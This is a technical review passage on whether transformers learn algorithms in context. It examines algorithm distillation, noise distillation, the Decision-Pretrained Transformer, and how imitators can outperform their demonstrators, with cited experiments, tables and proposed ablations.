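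Researchers can also change the kind of problem. In *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) trained transformers on three families of classification tasks, each best solved by a different known method. One method compares a new item with every example, another compares it with the average of each class, and the third condenses all the examples into a summary. A transformer trained on a single family drew almost the same boundaries between classes as that family's best method. A transformer trained on all three nearly matched the best method on each.

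Wu and colleagues tested whether the transformer had stored three algorithms and used the examples to choose one, which would be task identification with algorithms in place of tasks. They used a new family of tasks, in which an item's class depends on whether it lies within a certain distance of the origin. By their analysis, none of the three algorithms can do better than guessing on these tasks, however many examples it gets. The transformer's accuracy still rose with more examples, though it stayed below the best possible. It therefore can't have simply been picking one of the three algorithms, but it may have combined parts of them.

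Their other argument is weaker. When they shifted the input distribution but kept the three familiar families, the transformer's accuracy fell as the shift grew. They conclude that it had not learned to select among explicit algorithms, because such a selector would not be sensitive to the shift. That is true of an ideal selector whose methods work on any inputs, but a selector with imperfect copies of those methods could also get worse, just as gradient descent with a fixed step size does on larger inputs. A better test would compare the transformer's errors with those of each candidate algorithm under the same shift.

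### From regression to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) ask whether the match carries over to language models in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* There are good reasons to doubt it. Von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues trained their networks only on regression problems, so the weights served no other purpose. A language model learns to predict ordinary text, and its ability to use examples is a by-product. The construction proves that some weights can carry out gradient descent, but it gives little evidence about the weights that pretraining on text produces. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

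The comparison by Confavreux and colleagues, described earlier, supports these doubts. Their prompted Llama model made different mistakes from its fine-tuned copy. Strictly alternating labels also led it to wrong answers, although the order of examples makes no difference to the gradient step above, which adds them all up. These results count against a simple equivalence between prompting and gradient descent, but they don't exclude every version of the idea. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the whole model, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis concerns a much smaller model that exists only in the activations.

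### Training on the update rule itself

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extend the construction to reinforcement learning. One of their algorithms is SARSA, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. The estimate is w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and w holds the weights to be learned. After n steps, SARSA updates w by

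w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ [rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ] φᵢ

Here r is the reward, α is the step size, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracketed term is the error in the earlier estimate, measured against the reward that followed and the next estimate. As in regression, the update sums the products of errors and inputs, so one linear attention layer can compute it. The other algorithm, actor-critic, updates both a policy and a set of value estimates.

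Liang and Lai's network takes the last 20 steps and the current w as input and returns a new w. They trained it to minimise the squared difference between its output and the update SARSA would have made. As with MAML, people wrote the learning algorithm. Because its updates were the training target here, success can't show that a network would discover such a rule from rewards, or from demonstrated actions as in algorithm distillation. The experiment tests whether the network learned SARSA's rule or only an approximation that works on familiar data.

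Liang and Lai ran the network in a closed loop on 100 random decision problems not seen in training, each with nine states and four actions. The w it returned determined how the agent acted for the next 20 steps, and those steps became the network's next input, so errors could build up. They compared the network with the algorithm it had learned from (the teacher), a random policy, and an oracle, which is the best policy calculated from full knowledge of each problem. The table gives the average return after 100 updates for SARSA and 3,000 for actor-critic.

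| Algorithm | Network, 100 training problems | Network, 500 | Network, 1,000 | Network, 5,000 | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARSA | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Actor-critic | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With 5,000 training problems, both networks started near the level of the random policy and then improved towards the level of the oracle, closely matching their teachers. The teachers also fell short of the oracle, so the remaining gap comes from the limits of the linear estimates rather than from poor imitation.

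A network can closely match a known algorithm on single updates and still produce substantially different behaviour. The actor-critic network trained on 1,000 problems had weights with a cosine similarity of at least 0.993 to those in the construction, where 1 means identical up to scale, but its return was 0.32, compared with the teacher's 0.39. Small errors probably accumulated over the 3,000 updates.

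Liang and Lai then tested the frozen SARSA network on a 3 by 3 grid with a cliff in the middle. In its training problems, any action could lead to any state, so they would almost never have produced such a grid. After 100 updates, the policy based on the network's estimates reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA's. The best possible average was 4.50, and a random policy took 52.84. Recognizing a stored task can't explain this result, but we would expect it if the layer had learned the update rule.

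After training on 5,000 problems, the network achieved a return of about 0.40 with linear attention but at most 0.14 with softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use. A softmax layer of this size cannot represent the SARSA update exactly, so a network can fail to acquire a learning rule even when the rule is its training target. The actor-critic network's performance also depended on including in its input a quantity the researchers had calculated in advance from the current policy. When they supplied the raw description of each action instead, the return levelled off at about 0.31, even with 15,000 training problems.

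## Algorithm distillation and the ablations of its training data

Liang and Lai trained their network on the updates that a learning algorithm makes. Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation (AD), which trains a network only on the algorithm's outward behaviour, meaning the agent's observations, actions and rewards from its first poor episodes to its last good ones. They argue that a network can predict this behaviour well only if it learns how the algorithm improves. The trained network does get better at new tasks while its weights stay frozen. But training on data that did not come from a learning algorithm can produce the same improvement, and researchers have run few of the ablations (experiments that remove or alter one ingredient) that would show what AD learns from its training data.

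### How AD works

AD starts with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers choose a task at random, train a new agent on it until the agent does well, and save every observation, action and reward in order. This record is called a learning history, and the algorithm that trained the agent is called the source algorithm. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories in their grid environments and 4,000 in a 3D maze. They used A3C with 100 parallel copies of the agent for the grids, and a version of DQN with 16 copies for the maze.

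They then train a transformer on random stretches of these histories. Each stretch comes from one task and spans several episodes, in their original order. The network has to predict every action from what came before it, and training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

The index n runs over the histories and t over the steps, h is the history up to the previous step, o is the current observation, and a is the action that the source agent took. Rewards appear only in the network's input, so the loss is low when the network gives that action a high probability, whether or not the action was good.

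At test time the weights are frozen and the context starts empty. The network samples an action from its predicted probabilities, and the action, the reward and the next observation go into the context. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The network gets no demonstrations, so all its information about the task comes from the results of its own actions.

Laskin and colleagues expect the network to improve because the source agent gets better over each history. To predict the agent's next action, the network has to infer from the context how good the agent currently is and what a slightly better agent would do. If it does the same when the context contains its own episodes, it should keep improving. However, the agent barely changes from one episode to the next, so a network that simply continued the behaviour in its context would already predict quite well, and learning the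 improvement would reduce the loss only slightly.

### The main experiments

Dark Room is the simplest environment, with 81 possible goals and 20-step episodes. A harder version has 17 by 17 squares and gives only one reward per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 by 9 grid, with a reward for each. The possible key and door positions make 81² = 6,561 tasks, of which the training data covered fewer than 2,000. In Watermaze, the agent sees a 3D arena in first person, with coloured patterns on the walls, and has 50 steps to find a hidden platform that may be anywhere.

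Laskin and colleagues trained each network from five random seeds and tested each trained network on 20 more seeds. Each test lasted 1,000 episodes in the grids and 160 in Watermaze. They compared AD with two other methods. Expert distillation (ED) uses the same training but only on expert episodes. RL² trains a recurrent network to maximize its total reward over several episodes of the same task. Unlike AD, RL² interacts with the training tasks as it learns, here for a billion steps, so Laskin and colleagues treated its final performance as an approximate upper limit.

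AD's return rose in all four environments. Its final return matched that of RL² on the grids and was within 13% of it in Watermaze. AD also improved in fewer episodes than its source algorithm. ED's return stayed flat or fell in every environment except Key-to-Door, where it rose slightly.

The Key-to-Door result shows that AD did not just store one route per task, since most of the test tasks were new. But only the pairing of key and door positions was new. If the researchers placed them at random, each square held the key in about twenty training tasks and the door in about twenty others. A network that had stored how to reach every square could solve a new task by combining two stored routes.

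Reducing the number of training tasks does not remove this doubt. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. With that many tasks, nearly every square has been both a key location and a door location many times.

### What expert distillation leaves out

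The context in algorithm distillation (AD) spans several episodes, and this length alone might explain AD's success. Expert distillation (ED) controls for this by using the same network and context length, so the difference between the two must come from the data. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning progress in AD's data.

Learning histories differ from expert episodes in other ways. An expert in Dark Room always walks straight to the goal, so ED's training data contain almost no episodes without a reward. At test time its context begins with no reward, and its training data had no examples of what to do then. Laskin and colleagues explain ED's failure in much the same way, saying that the network has to explore but was not trained to. It probably walks to some square that was a goal in training and keeps returning to it. AD's data contain failed episodes, searching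 and gradual progress. ED's data lack all three, so the comparison cannot show which of them AD needs.

ED's slight gains in Key-to-Door fit this reading. The agent starts each episode at a random position, sometimes right by the key, and Laskin and colleagues think these starts let ED identify where the key is. ED may therefore be able to use a reward once it has one, and lack only a way to find it.

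In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating progress from failure by splitting each history into thirds. In the 9 by 9 Dark Room, the source agent found the goal in about 27% of episodes in the first third, 73% in the middle and 98% in the last. They trained AD on one third at a time and scored it by the area under its return curve over 100 episodes, as a fraction of an expert's.

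AD never scored above 0.4 on new tasks when trained on the first third of each history. When trained on the last third, it was competitive with networks that Tarasov and colleagues had trained to estimate the value of each action, provided the data covered many goals. They found this surprising, because the last third of a history contains little progress and is close to expert data. However, about 2% of its episodes in the small room and 18% in a 19 by 19 room are still failures. A modest number of failures may therefore be enough, even when the data show little learning. This evidence is only suggestive, because AD could be competitive with the other methods without performing well.

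### Starting from a partly trained policy

Laskin and colleagues also tested AD and ED after filling the context with episodes from a single policy. The policies came from different points in the source algorithm's training on held-out Dark Room tasks and ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. ED improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the policy in its context. AD improved on every policy until it was close to optimal, and got there sooner when the policy was better.

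So AD does more than continue the behaviour in its context, but the average curves do not show how. AD might walk straight to the goal as soon as its context contains a reward. Some runs would then jump to the optimum early and others late, so their average would rise smoothly. It would rise sooner for better policies, because they reach the goal more often and so make a reward in the context more likely. Alternatively, AD might improve a little in every episode, in which case each run would also rise smoothly. Plotting the runs individually, grouped by whether the starting context contained a reward, would distinguish these possibilities.

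### The lookup rule

Sceptical readers soon pointed out that Dark Room does not require general reinforcement learning. A simple rule is enough:

- If the context contains a reward, go to the square where the agent received it and stay there.
- Otherwise, wander at random.

The rule works because the tasks differ only in where the goal is, and because the agent can see its own coordinates. If the squares are numbered from (1, 1) to (9, 9), the agent starts at (5, 5). If it steps on (8, 3) and receives a reward, then in the next episode it can return in five moves, three across and two down, and spend the remaining steps collecting rewards. Even a goal in a corner is only eight moves away, which leaves 12 of the 20 steps. Every successful episode also adds a new reward to the context, so the context still shows where the goal is after older episodes drop out.

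The rule also produces what looks like a learning curve. If a wandering agent finds the goal in 10% of episodes, the share of agents that have found it after k episodes is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 65% after 10 episodes and 99% after 50. The average over many agents therefore climbs gradually, even though each agent improves in a single jump.

In Key-to-Door, the agent has to remember two squares instead of one. In Watermaze, it has to recognise places from the patterns on the walls, but it still only has to return to where it found the reward. In a refined version of the objection, the network acts more like a beginner the more its context looks like a beginner's episodes, so its exploration would be an imitation of an untrained agent's behaviour. Some of the exploration may also come from the training settings. In the larger Dark Room, AD did better with moderate label smoothing, which trains a network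 to keep some probability on every action.

Unlike a task identifier, the lookup rule works for any square, so a test on held-out goals cannot distinguish it from reinforcement learning. It counts as learning by the broadest definitions, since it improves with experience on every Dark Room task. But it would fail if "left" and "right" were swapped, or on any task where success requires more than returning to a place.

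The objection drew several replies. One was that either the rule or some real distillation might explain the results, and that narrow tasks are a reasonable place to start. This is fair, but it means the experiments do not show which explanation is right. Another reply cited Watermaze, where the agent has to navigate from images. This makes perception and navigation harder but adds little to what the agent has to learn from its rewards. A third reply was that a network good at predicting agents should be able to imitate a crude learning algorithm, so AD's success was unsurprising either way.

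The same discussion raised the question of why AD does not learn slowly if it learned to imitate slow learners. Repeating a successful episode may be such an easy pattern to pick up that it dominates the network's predictions, which would favour the lookup rule. Or successful behaviour may be more predictable than failure, so that small distortions in the network's choices tend to favour success.

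### Histories with no learner in them

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, trained the same kind of network on fake learning histories. For the grid tasks they wrote a program that knows where the goal is and walks there, and then mixed random moves into its behaviour. With five possible actions, it takes each one with probability

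P(action) = ε/5 + (1 − ε) · P(action under the fixed policy)

The noise level ε starts at 1, so that every move is random, and falls a little after each step until it reaches 0. The last 10% of the data has no added noise. The data looks like the record of an agent learning the task, but the program that produced it improves only because ε falls. It was given the goal from the start, and nothing that happens in one episode affects what it does in the next.

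In Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues used 65 goals for training and the other 16 for testing. The network improved over its test episodes on the new goals, as it also did in Key-to-Door and Watermaze. On the two grid environments, it performed about as well as AD and far better than ED. It could also outperform the policy behind its data when they never removed all of the noise.

Laskin and colleagues infer from AD's improvement that it learned the source algorithm's way of improving. But the fake histories contain no such algorithm, and networks trained on them improve about as well, so the improvement is weak evidence that AD distilled its source. AD may still have copied something particular to A3C. Showing this would require a trait that differs between source algorithms and reappears in the networks trained on their histories, such as the order in which they try out actions.

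To predict the next action in a fake history, a network has to work out where the goal is and how large ε currently is. This is the lookup rule with adjustable noise, much like the refinement above.

The pace of the fake progress did matter. Zisman and colleagues took a Key-to-Door policy half as good as the best one, kept the amount of data fixed, and spread the decline in ε over 200 to 10,000 episodes per task. The network did best with 2,000. They suggest that a faster decline leaves too little exploration in the data, and that a slower one makes the improvement too small to detect within a context. So AD may well depend on gradual progress in its data, even if that progress doesn't have to come from learning. Starting at ε = 0.5 instead of 1 made no difference.

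Later work has adopted the shortcut of replacing real learning runs with a program whose noise declines. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) describes real Q-learning runs for its grid worlds and such a program for its image-based environments, and calls both kinds of data "learning histories". Readers therefore have to check whether the data came from a learning algorithm before concluding that a network distilled one.

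### Predicting the best action

Another method does without the order of the histories. Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Each training example consists of a set D of interactions with one task, a separate state s, and the best action a\* in that state. The network M learns to predict the best action by minimising

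−Σⱼ log M_θ(a\* | s, Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ contains the first j interactions. These can be random moves, and they don't have to progress from bad to good. The target is always the best action, however poor the behaviour in the context. At test time, DPT starts with an empty context, samples its actions from its predictions, and adds each finished episode to the context.

Lee and colleagues tested DPT in a 10 by 10 Dark Room with 80 training goals and 20 held-out ones. Over 40 episodes, it solved the new tasks faster than AD on average and reached a higher final return than RL².

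DPT explores although its training targets never include an exploratory action. Before it has found a reward, the goal could be on any square it hasn't visited, so its prediction of the best action is spread over several directions, and sampling from that prediction makes it explore. Lee and colleagues prove that a slightly modified DPT performs posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution perfectly. Posterior sampling draws a task at random, in proportion to how probable each task is given the data so far, and acts as if that task were the true one. This is a form of task identification, and here it produces exploration and a rising return.

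They also prove that, under idealised conditions, two quite different algorithms for generating the contexts lead to the same trained network, as long as both based their actions only on what they had observed in the task and both can produce the same contexts. The proof doesn't cover AD, whose targets are the source algorithm's own actions, but it shows that a network can learn in context from reinforcement learning data without taking anything from the algorithm that produced the data.

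Lee and colleagues compared AD and DPT on the same data. They trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training tasks. AD learned to predict the next action in these histories. A version of DPT took its contexts from the same episodes and its target actions from the trained agents. This version did about as well as DPT with optimal targets, and better than AD. The episodes were therefore more useful when the network did not have to reproduce PPO's progress.

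Another comparison counts against the idea that AD learned only the lookup rule. Lee and colleagues gave AD and DPT contexts of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1. DPT then earned 61.5, and it went straight to the goal whenever the context contained a step onto it, as the lookup rule would. AD did worse with random contexts, though it did well with expert ones. Lee and colleagues explain that AD learns to improve on the policy in its context, but not necessarily to produce the best one. AD's results fit both the refined objection, that AD behaves like a beginner when its context looks like a beginner's, and the view that it improves by small steps.

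### Which ablations would decide

Changing one feature of the training data at a time could show what AD learned. The table shows what each of three explanations predicts for five such tests in Dark Room.

| Test | Lookup rule | Copy of the source's pace | Learning procedure distilled from the histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the episodes in the training data | Still returns to rewarded squares, but less reliably | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |
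| Set all rewards in the test context to 0 | Keeps wandering | May still improve, if it judges its stage from recent behaviour | Does not improve |
| Swap the rewards of a good and a poor episode in the context | Goes where the record now places the reward | Continues the more skilful episode | Goes where the record now places the reward |
| Fill the context with another goal's history | Returns to the old goal until that reward drops out | Walks to the old goal like an expert | Tries the old goal, then searches elsewhere |
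| Compare AD with a hand-coded lookup rule | Same curve | Slower than the rule | Similar in Dark Room, better where returning to a place is not enough |

Shuffling would make the lookup rule less reliable because poor episodes would often follow good ones. The best prediction after a reward would then be a mixture of skilful and clumsy moves. A drop in AD's performance would therefore not be enough to show that AD depends on real learning progress; its improvement would have to disappear.

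#### Episode order

Tarasov and colleagues trained AD on shuffled episodes in a 19 by 19 Dark Room and a 13 by 13 Key-to-Door. They compared it with the same transformer trained to estimate action values. The value-trained networks beat AD on average, with one exception in the larger Dark Room. They also beat AD on most of the ordered data, so this comparison does not show how much shuffling lowered AD's performance. Comparing AD's scores on ordered and shuffled data would not show it either, because Tarasov and colleagues kept only every fourth or eighth episode of the ordered histories but every episode of the shuffled ones. A clean test would use the same episodes in both conditions and plot the return over time.

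Other in-context learners can learn from unordered episodes. In the larger Dark Room, two of the three value-trained methods did better on randomly ordered episodes than on episodes sorted from low to high return, which Tarasov and colleagues could not explain. *ReLIC* (2024) describes a reward-trained agent whose success rate was 3% lower when the episodes in its training contexts were not shuffled. Neither result transfers directly to AD, because AD's only training signal is the next action in the history.

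The order of earlier attempts can affect a prompted language model's answers more than the rewards attached to them. When Kwon and colleagues moved the most successful earlier attempt to the end of the record, the model reproduced it in 13.2% of its answers, up from 3.0%. Changing the rewards shifted such reproduction rates by at most 1.4 percentage points.

#### Rewards

Evidence about rewards in AD itself is indirect. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a version of AD that receives the return still to come in the episode instead of the rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, this number hardly changes until the agent succeeds, so the network gets little feedback. This version did worse than the paper's own method, which adds an estimate of future reward to the context. A version that replaced this estimate with a number depending only on the time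 step also did worse than the paper's method. A signal of elapsed time therefore cannot replace one based on the history. However, neither test compares AD with true rewards to AD with false ones. When Tarasov and colleagues kept the rewards and added the return still to come, AD's average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.68.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) set every reward in a transformer's context to 0 and examined its internal representations. The representation of the rewarded place was sometimes further from those of other places with the true rewards than with the zeros. The rewards therefore affected the network's representations, but the comparison does not show whether they changed its actions.

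Results for language models conflict. Kwon and colleagues found that false or missing scores made little difference, but in *Reward Is Enough* (2025), performance dropped when all rewards were 0. In one of that paper's tests, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. The only feedback was a score, and the abstracts kept getting closer to the real ones over 200 attempts, which is hard to explain as recall. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A programming problem is often within the model's ability from the start, so copying an earlier attempt brings it close to a solution, whereas improving an attempt at an unseen abstract depends much more on the score.

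#### Another task's history

Kwon and colleagues also gave a model attempts at a different problem. On one set of programming problems, this lowered the average share of tests passed to 0.122, from 0.250 with attempts at the right problem. Reordering the lines of the model's own attempts barely changed the share, which was 0.243 with reordering and 0.245 without. The attempts did not have to be coherent solutions as long as they concerned the right problem.

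Lee and colleagues gave DPT expert demonstrations of two tasks and tested it on a third, which it solved by joining parts of the demonstrated paths. This shows that DPT can recombine parts of its context, but not that it would stop following a misleading one. Laskin and colleagues could easily adapt their test with partly trained policies to check this for AD, by pairing each policy with the wrong goal and recording how many unrewarded visits AD makes before it searches elsewhere.

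#### The lookup rule as a baseline

None of the comparisons by Laskin, Zisman, Lee or Tarasov and their colleagues includes a hand-coded lookup rule, although it would take only a few lines of code and no training. The rule should have two versions, one that wanders at random until it finds a reward and one that searches systematically. The systematic version would be hard to beat, since it needs at most four episodes to find the goal in the 9 by 9 Dark Room. The random version is the more useful comparison for AD. If AD finds new goals no faster than the random version, its exploration is no evidence that it learned anything about exploring from the source algorithm.

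## The demonstrator ceiling and the ways past it that need no learning

A network that only copies its demonstrator can still outperform it, either because the network makes fewer random mistakes or because researchers shortened the record it copied. Researchers often expect a copy to do no better than its demonstrator, so they conclude that a network that beats its training data has learned more than imitation.

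### Three ceilings

The demonstrator sets three limits: the return of the best policy in the training data, the return the source algorithm reaches if it trains on a task until it stops improving, and the number of episodes it needs to reach that return.

Either of the first two limits can be the higher one. If researchers stop recording halfway through training, the source's final return will be higher than that of any policy in the data. If training is unstable, the best policy in the data may come from the middle of one lucky run and have a higher return than the source's final average.

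Laskin and colleagues ran their source algorithms until they converged, so the first two limits should be close together. The source algorithm's final performance was slightly higher than AD's, so AD exceeded neither limit. This small shortfall is easier to excuse because, as they point out, the source produces a separate set of weights for each task, while AD uses one set for all of them. On slot-machine problems, their source was UCB, which already explores efficiently, and AD did nearly as well as UCB on the unfamiliar versions.

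A stricter test of the first limit would train AD on histories cut off early and check whether it improves past the source's return at the cutoff. It should if it has learned a general way of improving a policy. Tarasov and colleagues came close to this test by training AD on only the first third of each history. But they compared AD with an expert and with other training methods, not with the source's return at the cutoff.

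### Where AD's speed comes from

AD did exceed the third limit, needing far less experience than its source in every environment. Laskin and colleagues conclude that it learned a more data-efficient algorithm than the one that produced its data. They also call this gain a "byproduct" of turning many parallel streams of experience into one.

The source for the grid environments ran 100 copies of the agent at once, all training the same weights. If the source needs 50,000 episodes in total to solve a task, each copy plays 500 of them, so in a single copy's record the agent goes from random to expert in 500 episodes. A network that reproduces this record at the same pace will improve 100 times as fast as the source, counted in total episodes. In Watermaze, with 16 copies, the factor would be 16.

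Reproducing the pace is not enough on a new task, though. Each copy of the source agent improved partly because of rewards that the other 99 had found, but AD has only its own rewards, so it has to locate the goal from less experience than the source used. This is evidence that AD uses its context, but the source is easy to beat. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) points out that gradient-based algorithms change their policies gradually and keep repeating poor actions after they have found something better. An agent that follows a simple rule of walking back to a rewarded square has no such delay.

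Laskin and colleagues also tested a source with a single agent. They trained it on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then kept only every tenth episode, which left histories of 200 episodes. AD trained on these histories learned much faster than the source. But a network that copied the shortened histories exactly would improve ten times as fast as the source. AD's curve should therefore be compared with the shortened histories, but Laskin and colleagues compare it with the full-length source.

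Researchers could get a clearer answer by training AD on every fifth, tenth and twentieth episode and checking whether its speed doubled each time the gap did. Using every episode would be less informative. AD's context holds only a few episodes, and the source barely improves over so short a stretch, so AD might fail because its context would contain too little improvement to copy.

### A copy that makes fewer mistakes

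Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse how a pure imitator can beat the people it imitates. In their setting there are k experts, and each expert fᵢ gives a probability fᵢ(y | x) to every possible answer y to a question x. An expert picked at random answers each question in the training data. Given unlimited data, a network trained to predict the answers ends up with the average of the experts:

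f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Write R(f) for the average reward that f earns on test questions. Transcendence means that the network beats even the best expert:

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Whether this is possible depends on how the network chooses its answers. At temperature 1, it samples each answer with the probability it has predicted. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards,

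R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

and an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If each expert mostly answered the questions it was good at, the network might beat them all even at temperature 1, a case that Zhang and colleagues leave for later work.

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the answers that are already most likely, and close to 0 the network always gives the most likely one. This works as a majority vote. Suppose three chess players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one but plays the best move in the other two. The network gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position, because two of the three players choose it. If it samples, it plays the best move two-thirds of the time, as each player does, but if it always takes the most likely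 move, it plays the best move in all three positions.

A model that copies a single expert can outperform it without learning anything at test time, if the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose a task takes ten moves, with five possible actions at each, and the expert acts at random 20% of the time. A random action is right one time in five, so the expert picks the right action with probability 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. It completes all ten moves without an error with probability 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. The right action is still the most common in the data, since each wrong one has a probability of only 0.04. A copy that always takes the most common action therefore completes the task every time.

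Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players rated below a chosen limit. The models saw moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The models exceeded the ratings of the players in their data only at low temperatures. The weights were the same at every temperature, so the improvement came from how the models chose their moves.

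Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model limited to 1000-rated players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some, as estimated using the chess engine Stockfish. This pattern would make sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder.

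The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps those that most players share. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

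### Noise distillation's gains

The data for noise distillation comes from a competent policy with random moves mixed in, so majority voting should work very well on it. In one set of experiments, Zisman and colleagues lowered the noise during each history but stopped well before it reached zero, so even the best policy in the data made many random moves. The table compares that policy's return with the trained network's return on new tasks. The two probability columns are based on the assumption that the underlying policy always makes the same choice in the same situation.

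| Environment | Random moves at the end of the data | Probability of the intended action | Probability of each other action | Return of the best policy in the data | Return of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Room | 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 75% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 70% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The intended action is the most common one in all three environments, so always taking the most common action would recover the competent policy. Zisman and colleagues put the data policy's return at 40% of the best possible in Dark Room and 50% in the other two, which makes the best possible returns about 16, 2 and 1. The network reached just under 90% of each. It scored well above the noisy policy in its data but below the same policy without the noise, as we would expect if its advantage came from removing the noise.

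A vote cannot locate a new goal. Zisman and colleagues also trained an ordinary behaviour-cloning agent on the data, and it failed to generalise to unseen tasks. The network must therefore use its context to find the goal, then walk there with fewer random moves than the demonstrator. Finding the goal is adaptation, though the lookup rule could do it too. But finding the goal does not explain why the network outperforms its training data, because the demonstrator had the goal's location from the start.

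This explanation depends on how the network chose its actions at test time. If it took the most probable action, removing noise is enough to explain the results. If it sampled at temperature 1, a network that faithfully copied the last part of the Dark Room data would still make random moves half the time, so something else must have reduced them. The network may have learned that noise declines over a history and continued the trend beyond anything in the data. Running the same network at several temperatures would separate the two explanations, as it did for chess.

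The gains shrank as the data got worse. In Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues compared demonstrators limited to 50%, 30% and 15% of the best possible return, with the amount of data held constant. At 30% the network still beat its demonstrator, but it struggled to find the door. At 15% it learned to collect the key but not to find the door. With unlimited data, voting should work at any noise level below 100%, because the intended action is always slightly more common than any other. But the demonstrator limited to 15% earned only 0.3 rewards per episode, most of them presumably for the key. The training data therefore contained very few examples of an agent returning to a door it had found before, which left little data for the vote.

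In these experiments, the demonstrator was a good policy with added noise. Zisman and colleagues tried to make it more realistic by training a behaviour-cloning agent on noisy data and using that agent as the demonstrator. The network did equally well. But the cloned agent had learned from a good policy with random errors, so its most common actions were probably still the right ones.

A demonstrator with a bad habit, such as always taking two steps up before heading for the goal, would be a much better test. The detour is the most common behaviour in the data, so a majority vote would preserve it however low the temperature. If a network dropped the detour on new tasks because skipping it earned more reward, removing noise could not explain the change.

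### What theory allows

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a limit on how far a network trained like AD can depart from its source. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the difference in total reward over T steps satisfies

|R(network) − R(source)| ≤ c T² ( √(log(N·T/δ) / n) + √ε )

Here n is the number of learning histories, N measures how many different algorithms the network could represent, ε measures how badly the best of these fits the source, and c is a constant. With enough histories and a large enough network, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the network's reward approaches the source's. Lin and colleagues conclude that a network trained on a poor source will perform poorly however much data it has.

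The theorem does not rule out the gains described above, since it covers a network that samples from its predicted probabilities, and always taking the most probable action is a different algorithm. The bound is also very loose at realistic lengths. Laskin and colleagues' Dark Room test lasted 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, so T is 20,000. The two totals can never differ by more than 2T. If c is about 1, the bound is below 2T only with more than 100 million histories, and Laskin and colleagues had 2,000. The theorem therefore describes what imitation tends towards, and a network trained on limited data could still end up somewhat above or below its source.

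### Adding value estimates or planning

Other methods try to pass the ceiling by using the rewards in the data during training, or by planning at test time. When such a method outperforms plain imitation, the gain may come from the added training objective or the planning rather than from an improvement in the network's ability to learn from its context.

#### Q-learning objectives

Tarasov and colleagues kept AD's transformer but trained it to estimate the future reward of each action. They used three versions of Q-learning, which builds each estimate from the reward that followed an action and the estimated value of the next situation. This lets training combine parts of different episodes. If the agent reaches the key quickly in one episode but then gets lost, and in another wanders to the key but then goes straight to the door, Q-learning can combine the quick route to the key with the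 direct route to the door. The resulting policy can be better than any in the data.

On new tasks in the two grid environments, DQN, which has no special protection against gaps in the data, scored 16.6% higher than AD on average. IQL and CQL, which are more cautious about actions that are rare in the data, scored 23.7% and 28.8% higher. In XLand-MiniGrid, a harder set of grid tasks, Tarasov and colleagues report that these objectives doubled AD's performance. In the small Dark Room, AD did slightly better than IQL and CQL when the data covered only 20 or 40 goals with one history each.

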